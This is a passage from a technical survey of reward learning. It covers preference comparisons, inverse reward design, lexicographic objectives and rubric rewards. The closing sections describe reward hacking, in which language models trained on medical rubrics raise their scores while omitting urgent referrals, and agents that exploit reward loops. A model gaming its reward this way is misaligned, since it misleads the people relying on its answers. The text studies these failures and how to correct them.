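The danger zones compare the low-level rewards better, because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something. Here the difference was small. In iTHOR, the hand-written flat reward, which also restricted the apple trips, kept the robot away from the stool in every run. The flat rewards from the language model did worse than no extra reward. Robots trained with them lost an average of 35.2 points for closeness to the stool on egg trips, compared with 23.4 for robots trained on the task alone. The researchers found that these rewards penalised closeness only at the moment the robot picked up or put down an item.

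One printed flat reward for the kitchen robot has a different fault. For most of the task, it gives 5 points for any attempt to pick up or put down an item, regardless of which item is involved or whether the attempt succeeds. Under the reward as written, the robot could keep collecting points by reaching for nothing. Knox and Stone found this kind of loop, called a positive circuit, in people's feedback.

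### The salad task as a fairer test

In Kitchen, the state shows which ingredients the agent has already chopped, so a flat reward can express the preferred order. When the researchers wrote the rewards by hand, all the agents followed that order with either type of reward. The difference between 10.00% and 92.86% therefore comes from how hard it was for the language model to write a correct reward.

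The percentages imply that 10 of the 24 flat candidates led to a finished salad, with 1 of those producing the right order, and that 14 of the 24 two-level candidates did, with 13 producing the right order. Out of all 24 candidates of each type, about 4% of the flat ones and 54% of the two-level ones succeeded. The advantage is still large, but nearly half of the two-level candidates failed.

A two-level reward could simply check whether the agent had chosen "chop onion" after "chop tomato", whereas a flat reward had to determine from grid positions and movements whether the agent was about to chop an onion. The flat reward printed as an example mixes up the horizontal and vertical directions, so when the agent moves up, the code checks the square to its left.

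This result shows that naming subtasks helps, but not that the reward must have two levels. A flat reward with access to events such as "the agent is chopping an onion" might have been just as easy to write. The gap in Kitchen could also shrink as models improve, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with coordinates. In Rescue World and iTHOR, the state doesn't include the delivery history, so better code can't recover it.

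Qian and colleagues write that how easily people can specify reward machines still needs to be investigated. Systems such as *ARM-FM* had already begun to generate reward machines from language. A direct comparison between reward machines and two-level rewards would show whether named events and a small memory are enough.

### What people thought of the results

The researchers also recruited 40 people online and used the responses of the 30 who passed the attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Participants read the wishes, watched videos of agents that had completed the task and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed the wishes. They didn't know which method had produced the rewards.

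In Rescue World, agents with two-level rewards received an average rating of 4.76 for following the rule about delivering one type of supply at a time, compared with 2.42 for agents with flat rewards. The two groups received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. In Kitchen, the average ratings for chopping order were 4.47 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with flat ones. There, 71.43% of the two-level candidates received perfect scores from every participant who rated them, compared with 10.00% of the flat candidates.

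These ratings confirm that people could see the difference and that the automatic scores weren't misleading. But the participants were checking behaviour against rules the researchers had written. They didn't choose the rules, describe them to the language model or give feedback during training. The study therefore can't show how well the method would capture wishes that people struggle to put into words, which are a main reason for using evaluative feedback.

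### Subtasks and levels supplied in advance

The researchers also gave the agents their subtasks, which suited the wishes well. A robot with the subtasks "fetch an apple" and "fetch an egg" can alternate between apples and eggs. If its only subtasks were "clear all the apples" and "clear all the eggs", no high-level reward could make it do so. An agent can try to discover useful subtasks itself, but Klissarov and colleagues point out that this takes computing power and possibly extra experience, so it is worthwhile only if the agent can use the subtasks for long enough.

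In the prompts for two-level rewards, the wishes were already sorted by level, with the order of the items in one prompt and the stool in the other. The prompt for a flat reward combined them in a single description. A trainer who presses "bad" doesn't do this sorting, so a program that learned two-level rewards from such presses would first have to decide which reward each press should change.

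## Inferring a reward from comparisons, demonstrations and draft rewards

People can show what they want without rating individual actions. They can say which of two runs they prefer, do the task themselves, or write a rough reward function. A program then infers what they want by looking for the reward function that best explains what they did.

### Choosing between two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the method that most researchers now use for comparisons. Their program assumes that a person's choice between two clips depends on the sum of the rewards in each:

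$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. The probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Suppose the kitchen robot loses 0.1 points for each step and another point for each step within 1.5 metres of the stool. In one ten-step clip, the robot carries an egg clear of the stool, for a total of −1. In another, it spends two steps too close, for a total of −3. The difference is 2, so the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, that the person prefers the first clip. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers this to 84%.

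In practice, the program is given the answers and has to infer the rewards. After each answer, it raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers those in the other. The correction is larger the less likely the answer was under the predicted rewards. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the predicted rewards, and this training produces new clips to compare.

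Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the real reward in eight simulated robot tasks, although Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human feedback. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Comparing single moments instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. They suspect that the short clips confused people in the Atari game Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level with human feedback.

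When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned only part of the task. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

### Order in the answers and in the reward model

The program stores a comparison together with everything that happened in both clips. Let A be an apple delivery and E an egg delivery. If a person prefers AEAE to AEEA and EAEA to EAAE, the record contains the rule that apple and egg deliveries should alternate. TAMER loses this information because it stores a mark only with the current state and action.

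But a flat reward model can't use it, because no flat reward ranks both alternating orders above the other two. If the two comparisons are equally common and the person always prefers alternation, the best fit gives every answer a probability of 50%, however many of these comparisons are collected.

Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, and their own Atari rewards read the last four. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, go further with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In their version, a clip's score is

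$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to time $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The model can therefore reward the same pick-up differently after an apple and after an egg. It can also learn that one moment, such as a collision, decided the person's answer.

The researchers trained agents from recorded behaviour, using comparisons made by real people. The table gives average scores over eight runs, where higher is better. An LSTM is an older kind of network that also reads the history.

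| Tasks | Real task reward | Flat reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Lifting and moving objects | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Reading the history can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM did worse than the flat model at moving objects. The weights or the network's design may matter as much. None of these tasks has a rule like alternation, so the results don't show that the model would learn one.

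The kitchen example has other obstacles. When the agent trains, the model receives only as many past steps as a clip contains, so clips would have to reach from one delivery to the next pick-up, perhaps thirty steps later. The agent's policy would also need information about the last delivery. Kim and colleagues also drop the weights during agent training, so a moment that mattered greatly to the person counts for more only if its predicted reward is also large.

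*RLAF* (2025) uses a finite automaton instead of human judges to compare pieces of behaviour, and the learned reward reflects the order that the automaton encodes. Whoever builds the automaton must already know the rule.

A numerical reward also puts all behaviour on one scale. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* points out that most methods of this kind therefore can't represent a person who finds some outcomes impossible to rank. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they couldn't compare two clips, but discarded those answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a policy from pairwise preferences, which can express some goals that numerical rewards can't. It proves that in its setting, a policy that depends only on the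 current state can do as well as one that also depends on the past.

### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The kitchen robot is carrying an egg, ten steps from the sink. In one clip it takes two steps towards the sink, and in another it takes two steps away. The robot loses 0.2 points in each clip, so the Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

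Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. If the environment involves no chance, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the return to expect from a state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Ten steps from the sink, with 10 points for the delivery and no discounting, $V^*$ is 9. Two steps towards the sink raise it to 9.2, so the regret is $9 - (-0.2 + 9.2) = 0$. Two steps away lower it to 8.8, for a regret of 0.4. The lower regret wins, with a probability that again follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

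Regret also equals the negative sum of the actions' advantages, if each advantage compares the action with the best one available. COACH's advantage instead compares the action with what the agent usually does. In a game of chance, a bad decision increases regret even when the agent gets lucky.

The choice between the two accounts affects what a program can learn from unlimited answers. Knox and colleagues prove that answers based on regret always reveal a reward with the right optimal policies. Answers based on summed reward may not, for example in these cases:

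- **Tasks that can end early.** A reward of −0.1 per step and a reward of +0.9 per step predict the same answers for clips of equal length, because both sums rise by the same amount. But the second reward gives the robot a reason never to finish.
- **Gambles.** Suppose a risky action wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 the other half, while a safe one earns 0. A person who always prefers the higher sum ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9 points, when the gamble is no longer worth taking.
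- **Clips of one step.** The discount factor has no effect on the answers, so the answers can't reveal it.

Researchers often avoid the problem with early endings by making every attempt the same length. Christiano and colleagues also did this, but their stated reason was that the ending itself would give the agent information about the task.

Knox and colleagues studied how people compare clips by having Mechanical Turk workers judge clips of a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller penalties and bonuses for different roads, coins and roadblocks. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars, and people practised driving the van before they compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

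| How the model predicts an answer | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model, although both left much unexplained. With about 18 to 91 answers, rewards learned using the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, and with about 181 or more, rewards from both models always did. These results include extra comparisons that the researchers collected specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them. The participants knew the true reward, which a real trainer often can't put into words.

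In a task with subtasks, the regret account lets a person judge the plan from a short clip. A person who knows that an egg comes next can reject a clip of the robot heading for an apple, even if it never reaches one. But the person has to know what the best behaviour would be, and the learning program has to estimate $V^*$ for every reward it considers. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that adds the value of the last state and action to the judgement, but assumes only that the person understands how the current policy behaves. For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that preferences express regret.

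*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the two accounts predict the same answers if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Complete runs also contain the full order of deliveries, but a person must watch two runs of about 84 steps each to give one answer. The person could instead compare just the sequences of subtasks, much as PIPER's program compared sequences of subgoals.

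### Using an advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what a program learns if it assumes that people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. Instead of the reward, it learns approximately how much worse each action is than the best one, so the best action in every state should score 0 and all others less.

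This mistake is harmless if the scores are exact. Their total can't exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if the agent chooses a best action every time. The agent also learns faster, because each score already reflects the action's future consequences.

Comparisons don't determine where 0 is. In the sink example, a step towards the sink should score 0 and a step away −0.2. If the learned scores are all 0.3 too high, they become 0.3 and 0.1, which predict the same answers. A robot that picks the action with the highest score still walks to the sink, but one that adds up the scores can earn 0.4 points each time it steps away and back, so it never arrives. Knox and Stone found this positive circuit in people's marks, but here it arises even though the trainer never praised anything.

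Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated answers based on regret. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task was meant to end. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, where nothing more happens and the reward is 0, moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

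Picking the highest score avoids such loops, but it has the same drawback as myopic learning from marks. The 2023 paper recommends this approach when preferences reflect regret. It also warns that the usual method often gives agents an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or avoiding its end.

### What a demonstration leaves open

A person who can steer the robot can demonstrate the task. In behavioural cloning, the robot copies the person's actions, but small errors can lead it into situations the person never demonstrated. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward under which the demonstrated actions are the best ones, then trains the robot on that reward. According to Zhang and colleagues, this often produces more robust behaviour, but most algorithms have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward.

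Many rewards fit the same demonstration. A reward of 0 for everything makes all behaviour equally good, including whatever the person did. More usefully, suppose the person carries out the kitchen task in 88 steps, alternating and never coming too close to the stool. The same deliveries would have taken 84 steps with three of them too close. At 0.1 points per step, the demonstration was the better run only if

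$$3c \geq 4 \times 0.1$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step near the stool. So $c$ is at least 0.13, but it could just as well be 20. A run in the order AEAE also can't show whether the person wants alternation or that particular order.

Comparisons can narrow this down because they can include choices that a good demonstrator never faces. If the person prefers ten extra steps to one step near the stool, $c$ must be at least 1. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states this as a proposition. A demonstration shows only that one run is at least as good as others from the same starting state, while comparisons can rank any two runs, so they leave a smaller set of possible rewards. This result is about what all possible comparisons reveal together, since each one covers only two runs, while a single demonstration ranks a run against every alternative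 from its starting state.

The same work proves that comparisons can also reveal more than corrections. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a person gives a correction by improving an imperfect run, for instance by pushing the robot into a better position. Even so, a correction can show what the person objected to when the judgement "bad" does not. If the person pushes the robot around the stool and lets it carry on with the egg, they probably objected to the route, not the choice of egg.

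### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer tests a reward function in a few kitchens, adjusts it until the robot behaves well, and then uses it everywhere. If none of those kitchens had a stool, the reward function doesn't account for stools, and a robot that optimizes it exactly as written will carry an egg too close to one.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular draft $\tilde w$ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$, as judged by the intended reward $w^*$:

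$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \text{expected intended reward when the robot follows } \tilde w \text{ in } \tilde M\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then inverts this model of the designer to give a probability for each possible intended reward. This approach reverses Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward design problem and replaces the perfect search with a fallible designer.

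Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the stool is harmless or that each step near it loses a point. If the training kitchen had no stool, the draft works equally well in both cases, so the odds stay even. Now suppose the kitchen did have a stool, and the designer chose a draft that sends the robot past it for three steps over one that takes a detour of two extra steps. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who thinks the stool is harmless would make this choice 55% of the time, and one who wants the robot to avoid it would do so only 6% of the time. The probability that the stool is harmless therefore rises to about 91%. A missing penalty is evidence that the stool is harmless only if the designer had a chance to notice that the penalty was missing.

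Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where robots trained on grass and dirt later encountered lava. The literal robot drove through the lava. The other robot was uncertain about the reward for lava, and because its planning method avoided risk, it went around. In harder versions, the robot had no sensor category for lava.

The exact calculation usually takes too much computation, because it requires solving the robot's planning problem for every draft the designer might have written. One shortcut is to run the draft in the training environment and treat the resulting behaviour as demonstrations. This behaviour is ambiguous in the same way demonstrations are. If the draft always produces AEAE, the robot has no more reason to infer alternation than that fixed order.

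### One draft for each situation

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same assumption to make the designer's job easier. Normally, a designer adjusts the reward for one environment and finds that the change has broken the behaviour in another. They let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, with no need for the rewards to agree. If $\tilde\theta_i$ is the draft for environment $\tilde M_i$, the probability of an intended reward $\theta$ is

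$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_N) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

The robot then plans with the average of the rewards, weighted by these probabilities.

In the first study, 30 people on Mechanical Turk used sliders to set rewards for five small grids, once separately and once for all five together. A second study used a seven-joint robot arm that had to keep away from a person and fragile objects. Averaged over the two studies, drafting rewards separately took 51.4% less time than setting them together, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting reward also reduced the shortfall from the best possible behaviour in new environments by 69.8%.

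In the grid study, the researchers showed people the ideal path and asked for a reward that would produce it, instead of letting them choose what they wanted, because the study needed a correct answer to measure against. Everyone also wrote the separate drafts first, which Ratner and colleagues think may have slightly disadvantaged that method.

In further tests, the advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. The two methods did about equally well when every environment contained all of them. This suits a task with several wishes, because a designer could write one draft for a kitchen with a stool and only eggs, and another for a kitchen with both kinds of food but no stool. From each draft, the robot could learn roughly how many extra steps a wish is worth. It would have to use those amounts to infer what to do when alternating means passing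 the stool, since neither draft covers that case directly.

The method also assumes that the list of features is adequate. If no feature records the last delivery, writing more draft rewards will not add one.

### A common formula, and its weak point

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that all of these methods treat the person as choosing from a set of options, often without meaning to send a message. Each option $c$ stands for some behaviour $\xi_c$, and the person tends to choose options whose behaviour has a high reward:

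$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\xi_c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\xi_{c'})}}$$

| What the person does | The other options | The behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one clip | The other clip | That clip |
| Demonstrates a run | Every other possible run | That run |
| Writes a draft reward | Every other draft | What the robot does with it in the training environment |
| Switches the robot off | Leaving it on | The run up to that point, with nothing after it |

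With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Since every kind of evidence gives a probability for the same reward, a program can multiply the probabilities. But someone still has to fill in the table. For a press of "good", the last column would depend on what the trainer meant, which the formula doesn't determine.

A larger objection is that people don't choose the way the formula assumes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one further away. A program that assumes they considered both concludes that the near reward must be almost as good. In the tests, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the program knew how the person was irrational, it could sometimes learn more from their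 behaviour than from a rational person's.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the more general point that a formula can't be used to infer a reward from people's actions if it can't predict their actions when the reward is known. For demonstrations, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that assuming people choose noisily is much safer than assuming they choose perfectly. However, none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about the person's discount factor or how the world works.

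More encouragingly, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under assumptions it describes as mild, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Improving the model would then improve the reward. The kitchen robot's trainer still has a problem, though. Someone who watches a clip without knowing the previous delivery can't judge the order, and a program that assumes they knew will make the wrong inference from their answer.

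### Combining several kinds of evidence

Different kinds of feedback leave different gaps. *MAVRL*, which infers one reward from four types, compared the estimates from each type on a grid:

- Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left large areas undetermined.
- Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes gave a high reward to places that the agent passed through often on its way elsewhere.
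- Ratings identified the goal but said little about the rest.
- Stops showed what to avoid but hardly what to do.

Together, they let the program reconstruct the original reward closely. In the kitchen, a stop beside the stool could likewise supply information that a demonstration on a safe route leaves out. The grid's reward was flat, though, so the comparison doesn't show which types of feedback would reveal a rule about order.

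*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds the person's reasons to their comparisons. Reasons such as "it passed too close to the stool" and "it had just delivered an apple" would show which level of the task the answer concerned. But this method's reward depends only on the current state and action, so the program could act on the first reason but could act on the second only if the state also recorded the last delivery.

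## Ranking and weighing several objectives

The kitchen robot makes two trips to deliver eggs. One takes 25 steps but passes close to the stool, and the other stays well clear of it but takes 40 steps. A trainer who wants both speed and safety might press "bad" for both trips, and the robot can't learn from these marks that one trip was unsafe and the other slow.

Separate marks for speed and safety would remove this ambiguity. But the robot can't always do well at both, so someone still has to decide how much each one matters. They can give each objective a weight and add up the weighted scores, or they can rank the objectives strictly, so that speed matters only when two trips are equally safe. Researchers call this strict ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

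### When a weight can replace a ranking

Suppose that speed scores differ by at most 100 points, and that safety scores are whole numbers, so any two that differ are at least 1 point apart. The designer uses the reward

$$w \times \text{safety} + \text{speed}$$

With any weight $w$ above 100, such as $w = 101$, one point of safety outweighs any difference in speed, so the weighted sum puts all trips in the same order as the strict ranking.

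If safety differences can be arbitrarily small, no weight on safety is large enough to guarantee that it always takes priority over speed. At $w = 1{,}000$, a safety difference of 0.05 is worth 50 points, so a 100-point difference in speed outweighs it. Raising the weight to 10,000 fixes this case, but a safety difference of 0.005 is then worth only 50 points.

Routes can differ slightly in safety even if the robot either hits the stool or misses it, because each route has its own risk of a collision. If each collision lowers the safety score by one point, a route with a 1.1% risk scores only 0.001 points lower on average than a route with a 1% risk, so the weight on safety would have to be above 100,000.

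*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this strict attitude as an axiom called Safety First, under which a plan with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe plan. This conflicts with continuity, one of Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, which requires some gamble between a fast delivery and a collision to be exactly as good as a slow but safe delivery.

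Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy every classic axiom except continuity can still be represented by expected utilities. Each utility is a list of numbers, compared in order of importance. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is one unsafe outcome, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else.

A designer who knows the kitchen in advance may still be able to use a weight. A finite world has a finite number of policies that choose one action per state, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them, and a large enough weight on safety makes the right policy best. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result on strict priority, which concerns the order of all policies, including those that act partly at random, and not only which policy is best.

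Under a limit on risk, such as "at most a 10% chance of hitting the stool", the best policy may have to choose some actions at random, and it may depend on where the robot starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a strict ranking avoids both problems in a finite world with discounting, where there is always a policy that needs no random choices and is best from every starting point.

But a strict ranking can keep a robot from doing its task. If safety ranks first and every trip with the eggs carries some risk, the robot does best by leaving them on the table. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict rankings suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. For objectives of this kind, algorithms like *LPPG-RL* (2025) train an agent directly on the ranked objectives instead of combining them into one reward.

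### HERON: comparing one signal at a time

Weights are hard to set when the signals have different scales and affect one another. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, propose a method called HERON that asks an expert only for the signals' order of importance. It then works as follows:

1. The agent produces pieces of behaviour, and a program records every signal for each piece.
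2. The program compares two pieces on the most important signal. If they differ by more than a set margin, the better one wins.
3. Otherwise, the program moves on to the next signal. If no signal separates the two pieces, it discards the pair.
4. It fits a reward model to the results, using the same Bradley-Terry model that Christiano and colleagues used for people's choices, and trains the agent on that reward.

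In the experiments, the margin for each signal was one standard deviation of that signal in the collected data.

| Task | Order of importance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights at four junctions | Several orders of six signals, such as queue length and waiting time | Higher score than weighted sums |
| Writing programs | Tests passed, type of error, similarity to an expert's program | Solved 10.19% of problems within 50 attempts, against 9.81% for the best rival |
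| Following instructions | Correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Beat the starting model in 64.6% of comparisons, against 56.1% and 57.1% for two weighted sums |
| Four simulated robots | No clear order | Better than a weighted sum on all four, though only slightly on two |

The traffic agents even outperformed agents trained directly on the evaluation score. That score was a weighted sum, so the result suggests that HERON's reward was easier to learn from, not that the ranking was closer to what people want from traffic lights. An automatic search for good weights also produced strong agents, but it took 5 to 15 times as many rounds of tuning.

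The other experiments are less well controlled. For instructions, HERON's model learned directly from pairwise comparisons, while the models with weighted sums used a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the gap. For programs, the researchers also multiplied the learned reward by a factor that was larger for programs that passed all the tests. They tuned this factor by hand, so they still had to choose numbers as well as rank the signals.

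### Small differences and cycles

The margin stops a negligible difference in safety from overriding a large gain in speed. However, it can also make the preferences go round in circles. Suppose the margin is 2 points for safety and 0.5 for speed, and the robot has three routes:

| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Near the stool | 0 | 2 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 1 |
| Far from the stool | 3 | 0 |

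The near and middle routes differ by 1.5 points in safety, which is within the margin, so the near route wins on speed. The middle route beats the far one for the same reason. But the far route is 3 points safer than the near one, so it wins that comparison on safety. A single reward would have to satisfy

$$r(\text{near}) > r(\text{middle}) > r(\text{far}) > r(\text{near})$$

which is impossible. If the three comparisons are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all three routes the same reward, so the robot learns nothing from them about safety or speed.

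HERON can also train in several rounds, with new comparisons each time. A robot that starts on the far route could move to the middle route and then to the near one. Each change would count as an improvement, but the final route would lose to the first in a direct comparison.

Without a margin there would be no cycles, but any difference in safety, however small, would decide the comparison. Sorting the safety scores into fixed bands, such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, would also prevent cycles, but two nearly equal scores could fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Even without cycles, HERON ends up with a single flat reward, so the agent may still give up a little safety for a lot of speed.

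### Separate judgements of a text

Language models raise the same problem, since an answer can be complete but wrong, or correct but full of irrelevant material. Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced the single overall judgement with fine-grained human feedback, which identifies separate types of error. They designed three reward models, which Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *ALARM*. One checks parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another checks each sentence for false or unverified facts, and the third scores the completeness of the whole answer. Their accuracy in tests was between about 70% and 78%.

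ALARM keeps an overall reward $h$ and adds a reward for factual accuracy, $f$, only when the answer is already good. Leaving out an adjustable weight on $h$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h < 0.6 \\ h + \sigma(f) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so every answer above the threshold scores higher than every answer below it. About 30% of the starting model's sampled answers were above the threshold.

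In long answers to factual questions, 75.2% of the statements from the model trained with ALARM counted as correct, compared with 73.8% from the model trained with a plain weighted sum. GPT-3.5 preferred ALARM's answers to those from the weighted sum in 54% of the comparisons it decided, but this figure varied by about 6 points between runs, so the advantage is uncertain.

Lai and colleagues chose factual accuracy because, of four candidate aspects, it conflicted least often with the overall reward. This choice makes training more stable, but it avoids conflicts between objectives instead of resolving them, and a ranking is useful mainly when objectives conflict.

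### Rubrics and checklists

Since 2025, many researchers have trained language models with rubrics, which list criteria for the answer to a particular question. Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* and Viswanathan and colleagues' work on checklists are early examples. A second language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the usual reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

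where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight.

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations. Training requires rubrics for thousands more questions, so researchers often use collections of rubrics generated automatically from reference answers, such as RubricHub. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics they used. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that forbid something or check whether the content is true carried 8.6%.

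People don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading language models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which measures how well their verdicts match those of the human graders. This is within the range reported for agreement between human graders.

A rubric's weights raise the same difficulty as the weight on safety. Suppose a parent describes an emergency with their baby, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six minor tips. An answer that gives all six tips but doesn't say to call an ambulance scores $6/11$, or 0.55, while an answer that only says to call an ambulance scores $5/11$, or 0.45.

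A weight of 7 for mentioning the ambulance would rank these two answers correctly. But training maximises the average reward over many answers. If the model becomes 10 percentage points less likely to mention the ambulance, it loses 0.7 points on average, before dividing by the total weight. If it also adds a tip it used to leave out, it gains 1 point, so its average reward still rises.

### Meeting the criteria but not the intent

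*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| How the reward used the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
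|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. A version trained to write answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness.

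The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the weighted sum rewarded. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping helps because a minor tip earns nothing unless the answer also meets the other criteria in its group. A failure clause cancels the group's points if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care. But the reward is still the sum of the group scores, so good performance in one group can make up for failure in another. Using one overall score for the whole list worked about as well as grouping. It hides which criteria an answer met, but it also stops the model from collecting points for them one at a time.

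Mahmoud and colleagues separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric as causes of the problem. They trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, and had three stronger models check the judges' verdicts. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both judges made the same types of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

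The problem persisted with a better judge. The three checkers preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics contain too few penalties, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum. The second explanation has stronger evidence, because that study changed how the reward combined the criteria while keeping their wording the same. But even its best version recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so missing penalties may explain part of the rest. Neither study had people judge the trained models' answers.

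Other proposed remedies change the rubric or how it is used:

- Lv and colleagues (2026) mark some criteria as prerequisites, so that an answer which fails them can't earn full credit for what depends on them.
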